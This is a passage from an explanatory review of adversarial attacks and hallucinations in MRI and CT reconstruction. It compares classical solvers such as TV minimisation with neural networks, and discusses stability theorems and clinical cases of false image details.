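The last column is the square root of the ratio of the squared change in the reconstruction to the squared change in the data. Tikhonov regularisation, a classical linear solver that penalises squared differences between neighbouring values, was the most stable solver in the test with strong smoothing and the least stable with weaker smoothing. The strongly smoothed version was stable largely because it discarded much of the signal, and it was very inaccurate even before the attack. Robustness evidently varies widely among classical solvers.

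The attack's norm was also more than five times the typical norm of the noise in the training data, which may have put the networks at a disadvantage. The attack's strength is unclear too, because the text describes projected gradient descent with several steps, while the caption of the results mentions a single FGSM step. The experiment shows that networks can perform worse than TV minimisation on signals that suit it, but it does not isolate the cause.

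### A guarantee in a different measure

Auras and colleagues consider it too broad to say that classical solvers are vulnerable as well, because many of these solvers have a stability guarantee that standard networks lack. It applies to any solver that minimises ½‖Ax − y‖₂² + R(x) with a convex penalty R, such as total variation. Let x₁ and x₂ be its reconstructions from measurements y₁ and y₂. At each minimum, the slope of the whole expression is zero, so

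Aᵀ(Ax₁ − y₁) + p₁ = 0 and Aᵀ(Ax₂ − y₂) + p₂ = 0,

where p₁ and p₂ are slopes of R at the two images. (At a kink, where R has no unique slope, the equations hold for a suitable choice.) Subtracting the equations and taking the inner product with x₁ − x₂ gives

‖Ax₁ − Ax₂‖₂² + D = ⟨y₁ − y₂, Ax₁ − Ax₂⟩,

where D = ⟨p₁ − p₂, x₁ − x₂⟩ is never negative for a convex R. The right-hand side is at most ½‖y₁ − y₂‖₂² + ½‖Ax₁ − Ax₂‖₂². It follows that

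½‖Ax₁ − Ax₂‖₂² + D ≤ ½‖y₁ − y₂‖₂².

Whatever noise the attacker chooses, the measurements predicted from the reconstruction can't change more than the data did, and D must also stay small. For total variation (TV), D mainly measures whether jumps between neighbouring pixels appear, disappear or change direction. In an example from Auras and colleagues, the attack on TV minimisation preserved every jump in the signal and its direction.

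But this bound does not limit the ordinary error in the image. For total variation, a step from 0 to 1 and a step from 0 to 0.5 in the same place have D = 0. ‖Ax₁ − Ax₂‖₂ is also small when two different images produce nearly the same scanner measurements. This is how CG-SENSE, which has no penalty R, can satisfy the bound and still fail badly. The guarantee is an advantage of convex classical solvers, but it does not ensure that a radiologist sees the correct brightness of a lesion.

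### How fair were the comparisons?

The error an attack finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, as a better attack might find a larger one. The finding that classical solvers can fail is therefore more certain than any claim that networks are as robust as them. In classifier research, many defences seemed strong until someone designed a better attack.

In some of their experiments, Genzel and colleagues ran longer attacks against the networks than against TV minimisation. The attacks took 1,000 steps against the networks and 250 against TV minimisation for the ellipses with Fourier data, and 300 and 30 steps respectively for the 1D signals. If the shorter attacks missed worse perturbations, TV minimisation is less stable than it appears in the table, which would strengthen their case for the networks. On the knee scans, where the networks did best relative to TV minimisation, both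 attacks took 250 steps.

Even a long search can miss the worst perturbation for a network, because the network may have many separate weak spots. Genzel and colleagues respond that the gap between random and worst-case noise was consistent across their setups, and that the same attack exposed severe instability in a network trained without noise. These results make it less likely that the attack failed completely, but a worse perturbation could still exist.

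The tuning of the solvers could also bias the comparison. For the 1D signals and digits, TV minimisation received the exact size of the noise. For the ellipses, Genzel and colleagues chose its smoothing weight by trying many values on the test images, whereas each network used the same weights at every noise level. This favours TV minimisation, because a hospital would not know the size of the noise so precisely. But the networks also had an advantage, because they were trained on 25,000 ellipse images drawn from the same distribution as the test images. This gave them much more specific information than TV minimisation's assumption that most neighbouring pixels differ little.

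The choice of networks may explain much of the original disagreement. Antun and colleagues tested existing networks as other groups had trained them, while Genzel and colleagues trained their own with noise. Genzel and colleagues suspect that the earlier networks had not been prepared for noise, but that can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP was trained on data with random noise and still failed. Genzel and colleagues also analysed similar designs, not the same networks, and say they do not claim that every network is stable. Both groups can therefore be right about the networks they tested. The word "typically" in Antun and colleagues' conclusion is harder to defend, because they tested only six networks and never ran an equivalent attack on the classical solvers.

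In 2024, Heckel and colleagues reviewed the research on MRI, found no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive to worst-case noise than classical sparsity-based solvers, and called the robustness of reconstruction an open issue. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) described an attack that inserts false structures through invisible changes to the input, and concluded that state-of-the-art reconstruction algorithms are highly unstable. This is a reason for caution about the algorithms it covers, but to show that they are less stable than TV or wavelet minimisation, an experiment would have to attack those solvers just as hard.

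## Can a small perturbation change a diagnosis even when the overall error is small?

A small perturbation can change a diagnosis even when the overall error is small, because the diagnosis may depend on a ligament or lesion that covers less than 1% of the scan. An error confined to so small an area barely changes an average over all pixels, so whole-image comparisons do not show whether a solver preserves the details that matter most. Researchers have attacked such details directly and caused local damage in images reconstructed by both TV minimisation and neural networks. It is much less clear how often similar errors occur in hospitals, where the noise is not chosen to cause them.

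### A single bright pixel

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, argue that the ℓ2 error misses the most harmful artefacts. They illustrate this with two perturbations of an image, each with an ℓ2 norm equal to 10% of the image's. One is Gaussian noise, while the other is a distinct feature that a viewer could mistake for part of the picture.

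To produce artefacts of the second kind, they changed Genzel and colleagues' attack so that it only counts errors inside a small disk:

maximise ‖φ ⊙ (Rec(y + e) − Rec(y))‖₂ over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ η.

Here φ is an image that equals 1 inside a disk with a radius of 5 pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. For each of 50 ellipse images, the attack tried 64 positions for the disk and kept the perturbation that caused the largest change in any single pixel of the reconstruction. The measure of damage was thus the ℓ∞ norm of this change rather than the ℓ2 norm.

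Alaifari and colleagues also checked whether the perturbation e already contained the artefact. They turned e into an image r by setting the unrecorded frequencies to zero and inverting the Fourier transform. Their amplification factor is the largest pixel change in the reconstruction divided by the largest pixel value in r. The table gives the average factor for a mask that keeps 17% of the frequencies. Both networks use the Tiramisu design and were trained on data with added random noise.

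| Noise level | TV minimisation | Tiramisu | Tiramisu with a learned first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 2% | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 4% | 6.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 8% | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With TV minimisation, the artefacts were mostly isolated spikes, some far brighter than anything in the true image. At noise levels of 2% and above, the networks amplified perturbations much less than TV minimisation did, a contrast that Alaifari and colleagues emphasise. But at 0.5% and 1%, average amplification was about the same for all three solvers, and the networks' results varied widely from image to image. The experiment therefore shows no advantage for networks against the smallest perturbations, which are the hardest to notice. At higher noise levels, the spike is already visible in r.

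A perturbation computed for a network at 4% noise produced similar artefacts with all three solvers, and the worst artefact appeared with TV minimisation. Perturbations computed for TV minimisation did not transfer to the networks, which shrank the spike instead of enlarging it.

### Why exact recovery brings back a false detail

The factor for TV minimisation is close to the number of pixels divided by the number of measurements, N/m, which is 65,536/10,941 = 6.0 for this mask. With a mask that kept 11% of the frequencies, N/m was 9.4 and the average factor was about 9. With one that kept 32%, N/m was 3.1 and the average factor was about 3.

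Alaifari and colleagues explain this with an example. Let v be an image that is black except for one pixel of brightness 1, and let the attacker choose e = Av. All N frequencies contribute equally to this spike in brightness, but r contains only the m recorded ones, so the spike's height in r is m/N, or 0.17. The solver receives Ax + Av = A(x + v). If compressed sensing guarantees that the solver recovers x + v exactly, the spike returns at its full height of 1, N/m times its height in r.

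The proof covers one-dimensional signals without noise. A single spike adds only two jumps to a piecewise constant signal, so a guarantee that covers the original signal also covers the altered one, given slightly more measurements. For randomly chosen frequencies, the number of measurements has to grow only with the logarithm of N. The factor can therefore grow without limit as the resolution increases.

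In this example, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of only √(m/N) = 0.41 is enough to change one pixel from black to white. If the image's pixels have a root-mean-square brightness of 0.3, the image's norm is about 77, so the perturbation is about 0.5% of that norm and the reconstruction error is 1.3%. The reconstruction is excellent by the ℓ2 measure, despite the wrong pixel.

However, the spike is a correct response to the altered data, like the false ellipses discussed earlier, so a solver that suppresses it must also suppress a real bright spot. The networks' smaller factors may therefore mean that they would lose a real detail of this size. Alaifari and colleagues note that training with noise affects how well a network recovers detail, and they expect networks trained with less noise to have different factors.

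The effect is also weaker for larger details. For a patch of k equally bright pixels, Alaifari and colleagues' lower bound on the amplification factor is N/(mk). With N/m = 6, the bound guarantees a factor of 1.5 for a patch of 2 × 2 pixels, but it doesn't guarantee any amplification for patches of more than six pixels. They acknowledge that a radiologist could ignore a single white pixel and present the spikes as a proof of concept. The experiment doesn't show whether TV minimisation can be made to produce a convincing lesion.

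### Attacks on real injuries

Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, attacked two networks, a U-Net and VarNet, that reconstructed knee scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual data. They used multi-coil fastMRI scans for which a companion dataset provides boxes around real abnormalities, and chose noise to maximise the error only inside those boxes. The noise in each coil was at most 2.5% of the coil's signal.

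A senior radiologist helped interpret some of the images. One scan showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. With 2% noise and an eighth of the data, the ligament looked thickened in the U-Net's image, which a doctor could mistake for an acute injury. VarNet's image could have led to a diagnosis of an old tear. In another scan, the attack made a ruptured ligament look more uniform, so a doctor might have missed the rupture.

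When the attack maximised the error over the whole image instead, the same ligament changed much less. This probably explains why Genzel and colleagues found that the medically important centre of the knee remained largely unaffected. Their attack also maximised total error, so it would not concentrate on the centre if changes elsewhere produced more error.

When Morshuis and colleagues added the noise to the full k-space data, the image hardly changed. This suggests that the networks strengthened or created the false features while reconstructing from incomplete data, although the noise may have contained a faint version of them, as in the example with the spike. VarNet's images were better than the U-Net's throughout, but as the noise increased, the quality of both fell at about the same rate, even though VarNet repeatedly compares its image with the measurements.

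Morshuis and colleagues measured the ordinary noise in the dark background of the scans and found it similar in size to their perturbations. They conclude that such perturbations could plausibly occur in practice. But similar size alone does not make them likely, because random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction.

Their second attack is more convincing on this point. It rotates the patient's anatomy by up to 5° before the simulated scan and rotates the reconstruction back afterwards. The angle is the only parameter, so they could try every value in steps of 0.1°. The damage was smaller than with noise, but in one example a rotation of 4.9° blurred the sprained ligament enough to suggest a tear. The same rotation had a negligible effect on a fully sampled scan. In this example, image quality dropped substantially over a range of angles, and patients do lie at slightly different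 angles.

Morshuis and colleagues had to use smaller versions of both networks because of limited computer memory, and they did not attack a classical solver. They showed possible misdiagnoses in individual examples but did not count how often a radiologist would have changed a diagnosis.

### Drawing a white line into a scan

An attack that maximises error does not control what the false detail looks like. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, published in February 2026, Buğday, Saeys and Peck chose the detail in advance. They ran a network F on the unaltered k-space data z and drew a short white line in the centre of the resulting image, which gave them a target image t. They also defined a mask M that equals 1 in the region of the line and 0 elsewhere. The attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

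‖M ⊙ (F(z + δ) − t)‖₂² / ‖M‖₁ + ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (F(z + δ) − F(z))‖₂² / ‖1 − M‖₁,

where no k-space value may change by more than 10⁻⁶.

The first part is small if the line appears in the reconstruction, and the second is small if the rest of the image stays the same. Each part is divided by the number of pixels in its own region, which is ‖M‖₁ for the masked region, so each is an average. Without this division, the few pixels of the line would contribute very little compared with the rest of the image. The attack needs no fully sampled scan, because the target comes from the network's own output.

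The search works like PGD. It starts at a random point, takes 150 steps of 10⁻⁷ per value, and keeps the best perturbation it finds. The attack alters only the real parts of the complex k-space values.

Buğday and colleagues attacked pretrained U-Net and VarNet models on fastMRI scans. The table compares each clean image with its attacked version, first as zero-filled images and then after the network reconstructs them.

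| Network and scans | PSNR, zero-filled | PSNR, reconstructed | SSIM, zero-filled | SSIM, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knees | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knees | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brains | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knees | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brains | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 1.00 | 0.98 |

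A PSNR of 50 dB means a root-mean-square difference of about 0.3% of the brightest pixel, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit file. The zero-filled images are therefore almost identical, but the reconstructions differ clearly.

Only VarNet's brain scans come close to showing a local change in an otherwise intact image. In many other cases the damage spread far beyond the line. In some knee scans the shape of the joint changed, and some brain scans appeared to have folds that did not exist. These changes may be worse for a patient than a white line, but they mean that the attack often failed to keep the change local. For the U-Net on brain scans, SSIM also had a standard deviation of 0.34, so the attack ruined some images and hardly affected others.

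### How small is a budget of 10⁻⁶?

How large a budget of 10⁻⁶ is relative to the signal depends on the size of the k-space values, which Buğday and colleagues do not report. The best available guide is the relative error between the clean and attacked zero-filled images, which averaged 1% to 2%. Morshuis and colleagues used noise in the same range, as did Genzel and colleagues.

We can also estimate the scale of the data. The usual Fourier transform preserves the ℓ2 norm, so if no k-space value changes by more than 10⁻⁶, the root-mean-square change per pixel is also at most 10⁻⁶. In the single-coil scans, this change was about 1% of the image's root-mean-square brightness, so that brightness can't be much more than 10⁻⁴.

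This weakens one piece of evidence for the attack's success. Buğday and colleagues take it as a sign of success that the quantity they minimised almost always ended up on the order of 10⁻⁸ or less. But if a typical pixel has a brightness of 10⁻⁴, even an error as large as the pixel's own brightness has a square of only 10⁻⁸. The example images and the drop in PSNR and SSIM are better evidence.

The budget is also uncertain because the published pseudocode clips the real part of every k-space value to between 0 and 1. Real parts are often negative, and setting them to zero would usually change the data by far more than 10⁻⁶. The experiments may not have included this step, but anyone replicating them should check.

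At a similar relative noise level, these networks seem much less stable than Genzel and colleagues'. On single-coil knees, the attack changed the U-Net's output by 17% on average, whereas 1% noise raised the error of Genzel and colleagues' U-Net only from 8.2% to 8.7%. The 17% is a change in output, while the other figures are total error, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Genzel and colleagues also trained their networks with added noise and used a different sampling pattern, either of which could have contributed.

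### Did the network invent the line?

The high similarity of the zero-filled images suggests that the line was not in the perturbed data, but it doesn't prove this. If two single-coil images of 320 × 320 pixels differed only by a line of 40 pixels, the line could still be about 8% as bright as the brightest pixel at a PSNR of 55.6 dB. Similarity averaged over the whole image can be high despite a faint line in the input or a false detail in the output. Buğday and colleagues also say that the perturbations are easier to spot in single-coil data than in multi-coil data.

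A better test is to reconstruct the same perturbed data with a classical solver and look for the line, as Genzel and colleagues did with the false ellipses. Buğday and colleagues did run TV minimisation on the perturbed data, but to see whether a large disagreement between the TV image and the network's image would reveal an attack. PSNR, SSIM and relative error between the two images were distributed almost identically for clean and perturbed data, so none of them could reliably detect an attack.

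This result could mean that the TV images contained the same false details as the network's images. It could also mean that the TV images lacked those details and that ordinary differences between the two solvers hid the change. Telling which is true would require inspecting the images, but the published comparison reports only whole-image measures.

Buğday and colleagues expected classical solvers not to hallucinate, so they used TV minimisation as a trusted reference and never attacked it. Since Alaifari and colleagues produced false spikes with TV minimisation, this assumption needs testing.

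### When a classifier reads the reconstruction

The attacks so far aim to change what the image shows. An attacker can also leave the image essentially correct and change how a program interprets it, as in the test described earlier in which Genzel and colleagues had a neural network identify reconstructed digits. They designed this test as a simplified model of automated diagnosis. If c is the correct digit and pⱼ is the probability that the network assigns to digit j, the attack solves

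maximise ( max_{j≠c} pⱼ(y + e) ) − p_c(y + e) over all e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ η.

The noise is added to the measurements, as in an attack on a solver, but it is chosen to produce a wrong label. Enough noise cut accuracy on 50 test digits to zero, both with learned solvers and with total variation (TV) minimisation, although the digit in the published example stayed legible.

Even a stable solver can't rule out a small perturbation changing the diagnosis. Suppose the solver amplifies noise by a factor of at most K, and the clean reconstruction is at an ℓ2 distance d from the classifier's decision boundary. Noise with a norm below d/K then can't change the label. If d = 0.5, the label is safe from noise below 0.25 when K = 2, and from noise below 0.5 with a more stable solver that has K = 1. Raising this threshold further without discarding real information from the measurements requires a more robust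 classifier.

Anyone who looked at the example digits would have noticed the classifier's mistake, but in the attacks on knee scans, the image itself could have misled a doctor.

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a model observer, a program that reads finished CT images. Hospitals use model observers in place of human readers to find out how far they can lower the radiation dose. This one looks for small cylinders in scans of a plastic test object, rates its confidence that a cylinder is present from 0 to 3, and estimates the cylinder's position. Although it is based on a U-Net, it is not a solver, and the attacks changed the pixels of the finished image rather than the measurements.

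A one-step gradient attack changed the confidence rating in up to about 75% of images while the perturbation was still invisible. It changed the position in about 25% of images with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the rating in 52% of images and the position in 55%.

The network computes both the confidence and the position as continuous numbers. Balli and colleagues then rounded the confidence to one of four ratings and counted a position as wrong if it was too far from the one a person had marked. The success rates therefore depend partly on where they put these thresholds, just as the damage to a reconstruction depends on what counts as a wrong diagnosis. So the one-step results don't by themselves show that predicting a discrete label is more fragile than predicting a position.

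Adversarial training cut the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack to 7%, or to about 13% when the training also covered positions, with no significant loss of performance on clean images. These figures may be too optimistic. The attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should succeed on almost every image. Yet before adversarial training it failed on nearly half of them, while a simpler one-step attack succeeded on 75%. The rounded ratings probably made the search difficult, so a better attack might also succeed more often against the retrained network.

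### False findings without an attacker

Networks can also lose or add details without adversarial noise. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, some of the best networks missed small abnormalities when they had only an eighth of the usual data. The missing measurements might have made these errors unavoidable. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, cited by Morshuis and colleagues, networks often failed to reconstruct small features inserted into scans even though the data contained the necessary information.

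In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025) give an example from CT. A network sharpened an image whose resolution had been reduced fourfold, and the result contained two extra loops of bowel and some features resembling plaque. These additions became evident only in comparison with the full-resolution image.

Granstedt and colleagues argue that a network can lead to worse care than a classical method even if it makes fewer serious errors, because its errors look real. Doctors recognise the streaks caused by missing CT views and know not to trust them. This concern is reasonable, but classical solvers can also mislead doctors. TV minimisation, for example, may smooth away a small lesion and leave an image that looks normal. Granstedt and colleagues reply that smoothing is predictable, so a radiologist who suspects it can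 switch it off and look again.

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital case involving a 30-year-old man with pain in his right hip. Radiologists in Bern scanned the joint twice in the same examination, once conventionally and once with an accelerated scan reconstructed with Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial network from Siemens Healthineers. Acceleration cut the scan time from 3:03 to 2:03 minutes. The conventional images showed an intact joint, but the accelerated ones falsely showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a defect on the head of the femur. The errors appeared in at least 11 consecutive images, so a radiologist could not have dismissed them as a flaw in a single slice.

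This is an uncontrolled observation of one patient, and it gives no estimate of how often such errors occur. Bosbach and colleagues treated the conventional scan as correct and do not report a surgical examination that could confirm it. The two scans also differed in more than the network. The accelerated one measured each slice once instead of twice, skipped more of k-space, and had pixels with about a quarter of the area, all of which reduce the signal available for each pixel. The patient may also have moved between scans. The radiologists would have had to also reconstruct the accelerated data with a classical solver to find out whether the network caused the false defects.

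## When must an accurate solver be unstable?

An accurate solver must be unstable if it correctly reconstructs two clearly different images whose measurements are almost identical, because a tiny change in the data then has to change its output a great deal. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; "kernel" is another word for null space) proves this for every solver, trained or not. The proof is only a few lines long, but it does not show how often real scans meet the theorem's conditions.

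### Two scans with almost the same data

Suppose a solver reconstructs two images x and x′ from noise-free data, each with an error below η, and the two sets of data differ by at most η:

‖Rec(Ax) − x‖ < η, ‖Rec(Ax′) − x′‖ < η, ‖A(x − x′)‖ ≤ η.

The direct distance from x to x′ can't be longer than a route through the two reconstructions, so by the triangle inequality

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − Rec(Ax)‖ + ‖Rec(Ax) − Rec(Ax′)‖ + ‖Rec(Ax′) − x′‖.

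The two reconstruction errors on the right are each below η. The reconstructions must therefore differ by more than ‖x − x′‖ − 2η, although the data differ by at most η. If x and x′ are more than 2η apart, dividing one by the other gives

amplification > (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η.

For any ε ≥ η, this is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant at Ax over all changes to the data of size up to ε.

For example, let x be a scan of a healthy patient and x′ the same scan with a small tumour. Suppose the tumour has an ℓ2 norm of 0.4 but changes the data by only 0.0056. A solver that reconstructs both scans to within 0.0056 must amplify that change in the data by a factor of at least (0.4 − 0.0112)/0.0056, or about 69.

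Even a much less accurate solver must be unstable. If its error on each scan is 0.1, a quarter of the tumour's norm, the same argument gives an amplification factor of at least (0.4 − 0.2)/0.0056, or about 36. Conversely, a solver that never amplifies a perturbation more than fivefold can change its output by at most 0.028 between the two scans, so its two errors must add up to at least 0.372. It may show the tumour at half strength in both reconstructions, or reconstruct the healthy scan perfectly and miss the tumour almost completely. TV minimisation could stay stable in the second way, by smoothing the tumour away. Gottschling and colleagues call this conflict the accuracy-stability trade-off.

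In the two-pixel problem with measurements x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 1.01x₂, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) are √2 apart and their data differ by 0.01. With η = 0.01, the theorem gives an amplification of at least 139. The exact solution has an amplification of 141, so the bound is almost tight here.

### Why fitting the data does not help

The proof applies to any rule that assigns an image to each set of measurements, including TV minimisation and a U-Net. Requiring the solver's output to fit the measurements does not remove the instability. A solver that returns the correct image for both the healthy scan and the scan with the tumour fits the measurements exactly in each case and still has the large amplification.

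If the tumour lies exactly in the null space, the two scans produce identical data and no solver can reconstruct both. This kind of instability arises when the data differ slightly, because a solver can then distinguish the scans only by reacting strongly to the small difference.

If an attacker adds A(x′ − x) to the healthy patient's data, an accurate solver will reconstruct an image with a tumour. Like the false ellipses that Genzel and colleagues found, the tumour is a correct response to the altered data. The mistake occurs because the measurements distinguish poorly between a healthy and a sick patient.

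The full theorem also covers solvers that are accurate on only one of the images. If the solver turns Ax′ into another image x″, the bound holds with x″ in place of x′. So a solver is also unstable if it reconstructs one scan well but produces a quite different image from nearly the same data, which is close to the definition of instability.

The theorem is consistent with the stability bound from compressed sensing. Suppose x and x′ are both sparse, and A satisfies restricted isometry with δ = 0.5 for the difference between them. Then ‖A(x − x′)‖₂² is at least half of ‖x − x′‖₂², so two images whose data differ by at most η can be at most 1.41η apart. The numerator in Gottschling and colleagues' bound is then negative, so their bound does not imply instability. They note that classical solvers typically avoid the instability in the theorem for this reason, provided the forward operator satisfies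 a suitable condition. But this applies only to images that fit the sparse model, and the known theorems do not establish such a condition for scans of realistic size.

### A stable solver can also add false details

One might hope that a sufficiently stable solver would avoid false tumours. However, Gottschling and colleagues prove that stability can itself lead to a hallucination. Suppose a solver has an amplification of at most L everywhere and reconstructs x + d correctly to within δ, where d is a detail that changes the data by at most δ. When the same solver receives data from x with noise of up to δ, those data are at most 2δ away from the data of x + d. Its output can therefore move by at most 2Lδ, so

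‖Rec(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ.

With L = 2 and δ = 0.01, the output is within 0.05 of an image that contains the detail, although the true image does not contain it. If the detail has a norm of 0.4, it will be clearly present in the output.

A solver that can reconstruct a tumour that barely affects the data must therefore do one of two things for a healthy patient with otherwise identical anatomy. It must either show the same tumour or react strongly enough to the tiny difference in the data to leave the tumour out. A solver that never shows such tumours avoids both problems but misses real ones.

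Gottschling and colleagues call the false addition "detail transfer" and produced it deliberately. They trained a network on a brain image with two artificial details, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure, using 20% of the Fourier data. They designed the Mickey Mouse figure to lie in the null space, whereas the thumb clearly affected the data. When the network reconstructed the brain without these details, it added the Mickey Mouse figure but not the thumb. In a similar CT experiment with 50 views, a network that had learned to reconstruct an image containing the word "SIAM" added the word to an image without it.

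These experiments confirm the mechanism, and the absence of a false thumb shows that the mechanism depends on the null space rather than on memorisation alone. But the details were artificial, and Gottschling and colleagues placed them where the scanner could hardly detect them. Whether a real lesion behaves like Mickey Mouse or like the thumb depends on how much of it the scanner records.

### How much of a real detail goes unrecorded?

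In MRI we can estimate this from the frequencies that make up a detail. With the radial mask that Genzel and colleagues used for the ellipses, the recorded part of a single bright pixel has 0.41 times the pixel's norm, as in the earlier spike example. A solver that perfectly reconstructs images with and without this pixel therefore needs an amplification of only 1/0.41, or about 2.4.

A larger, smooth lesion should be easier to detect than the single pixel, because it consists mainly of low frequencies, which a radial mask records densely since all its lines pass through the centre of k-space. The factor of about 70 in the tumour example requires the recorded part to have only 1.4% of the tumour's norm, or 0.02% of its squared norm. A compact tumour is unlikely to meet this condition with a radial mask. Fine texture may come much closer to meeting it, and an intact ligament may differ from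 a slightly torn one mainly in texture.

Robustness also depends on the choice of mask. Genzel and colleagues' main knee experiments used 50 radial lines, which covered about 17% of k-space. They repeated the attack with the mask from the original fastMRI challenge, which records complete vertical lines and covers about 23%. Both TV minimisation and a Tiramisu network were less robust with this mask, despite having more data, and their images showed false lines.

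One explanation is the null space. A pattern of vertical stripes varies only from left to right, so its frequency lies on the horizontal axis of k-space. If the mask skips the vertical line through that point, the scanner records nothing of the pattern. Limiting the height of the stripes spreads their frequencies up and down the same skipped line, so the scanner misses shorter stripes too. Radial lines run in many directions, so a pattern that spreads out in k-space is likely to cross some of them. With the vertical mask, a small change in the data can therefore correspond to a large change in vertical features.

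The comparison is imperfect because the images with the vertical mask came from emulated single-coil data and those with the radial mask from multi-coil data. Genzel and colleagues warn that the signal-to-noise ratios are therefore not directly comparable. They also illustrate the effect with one randomly selected image rather than with average errors. The network had an SSIM of 0.765 on the public fastMRI leaderboard, compared with 0.783 for the best method, so it was not unusually weak. A learned and a classical solver deteriorated in the same way, which supports their view that the measurements were responsible. If they are right, engineers could make both kinds of solver more robust by choosing a better mask, without collecting more data.

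### How likely is damaging noise?

The argument so far concerns one carefully chosen perturbation. If the solver is continuous, slightly different perturbations do almost the same damage, so the harmful ones fill a small ball in the space of possible noise. Gaussian noise has a positive probability of landing in any ball, so Gottschling and colleagues conclude that instabilities and hallucinations are not necessarily rare.

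But a positive probability may be far too small to matter, because random noise usually has only a small component in any one direction. With 10,941 independent Gaussian values, that component has a standard deviation of about 1/105 of the noise's typical norm. If harm requires a component as large as the whole norm, the component would have to be about 105 standard deviations from its mean in the harmful direction. The probability of this is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so it would never happen in practice. The risk is greater for a solver that has many harmful directions or that a smaller component can destabilize, but the theorem does not establish how common such solvers are.

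Gottschling and colleagues also show that Gaussian noise with a small non-zero mean can cause damage with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The mean can be the harmful perturbation itself, with a little random variation around it, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. They acknowledge that they don't establish how large the random part is. In a further theorem, the variance can shrink towards zero as the number of measurements grows, but the high probability again requires a mean close to A(x′ − x).

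Noise with a non-zero mean would describe a scanner with a systematic fault, which adds the same error to every scan. To test a version of this, Gottschling and colleagues computed worst-case noise for AUTOMAP on one image, used it as the mean of random noise, and added that noise to the data of a different image. The reconstruction had obvious artefacts. So a harmful direction can affect more than one image, and a fault that happened to point in that direction could cause repeated failures, though the experiment provides no evidence that real faults point that way.

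They also found an example in which ordinary zero-mean noise made another network, DeepMRI-net, remove a feature from an image. This example is more relevant to daily practice because the noise was not biased towards the failure, but a single example does not show how often such failures occur.

Clinical studies better show how often networks add artefacts, but they usually cannot identify the cause. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of brain MRI with Deep Resolve Boost, the commercial network from the hip case. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. These artefacts are not necessarily realistic false details, and the missing measurements may have caused them without any instability.

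### Does training lead to the dangerous case?

Training rewards a network for small errors on its training images. If two of those images are clearly different but have almost the same data, and the network reconstructs both well, the theorem guarantees that the network is unstable. Gottschling and colleagues therefore argue that standard training may encourage instability.

It is less clear whether ordinary training sets contain such pairs. Two patients' knees differ in size, shape and position, which changes many of the recorded frequencies. Two images with nearly identical data would probably have to show the same anatomy and differ only in a detail the mask misses. The pair does not have to be in the training set, though. A network that generalises well may accurately reconstruct both a new patient's scan and a hypothetical version of it with a lesion, and the theorem then applies to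 those two images.

Another of their theorems concerns a solver that is accurate on a finite set of images, which may include both the training and the test set. They show that, for a detail that is almost invisible in the data, there are infinitely many larger classes of images on which the solver falsely adds that detail to nearly every image outside the original set. The basic idea is to remove the detail from an image that the solver reconstructs accurately. This hardly changes the data, so the solver still returns the version with the detail. Good test results therefore can't rule out hallucinations on other images of the same class.

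But the class in the theorem is constructed for a given solver, specifically to make it fail. The theorem does not show that images of future patients' knees form such a class. It also includes an algorithm that avoids hallucinations throughout the class by producing a different network for each set of measurements. This is possible partly because its measurements contain no noise, so they can reveal even tiny differences between images.

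A solver with a small training error can also fail to achieve the smallest possible worst-case error. Suppose we measure only the sum of two pixels, the possible images are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and the training set contains only the first. Both images have a sum of 1, so a solver with no training error returns (0.2, 0.8) for both, and its error on the second is 0.85. Returning their average, (0.5, 0.5), would give an error of 0.42 on each. Gottschling and colleagues prove that this conflict exists for uncountably many image classes and training sets. For some other classes, no solver with limited amplification can achieve a small error on every image.

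To demonstrate the trade-off in practice, they repeated one of Genzel and colleagues' experiments and trained three versions of ItNet, one each on data with no noise, little noise and a lot of noise. The network trained without noise was the most accurate on clean data and the least stable under attack. The one trained with the most noise was the most stable but the least accurate. The networks had the same design and training images, so the differences in accuracy and stability came from the noise alone. The experiment does not show that any of them reached the best possible combination of the two.

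The 2020 preprint of *The Troublesome Kernel* was subtitled "why deep learning for inverse problems is typically unstable". The subtitle of the version published in SIAM Review in 2025 instead mentions hallucinations, "no free lunches" and a trade-off. The new subtitle fits the theorems better, since they show what follows if a solver is too accurate on certain images but do not show that a typical network is too accurate on them. Gottschling and colleagues also state that they do not aim to promote classical solvers over learned ones.

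### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

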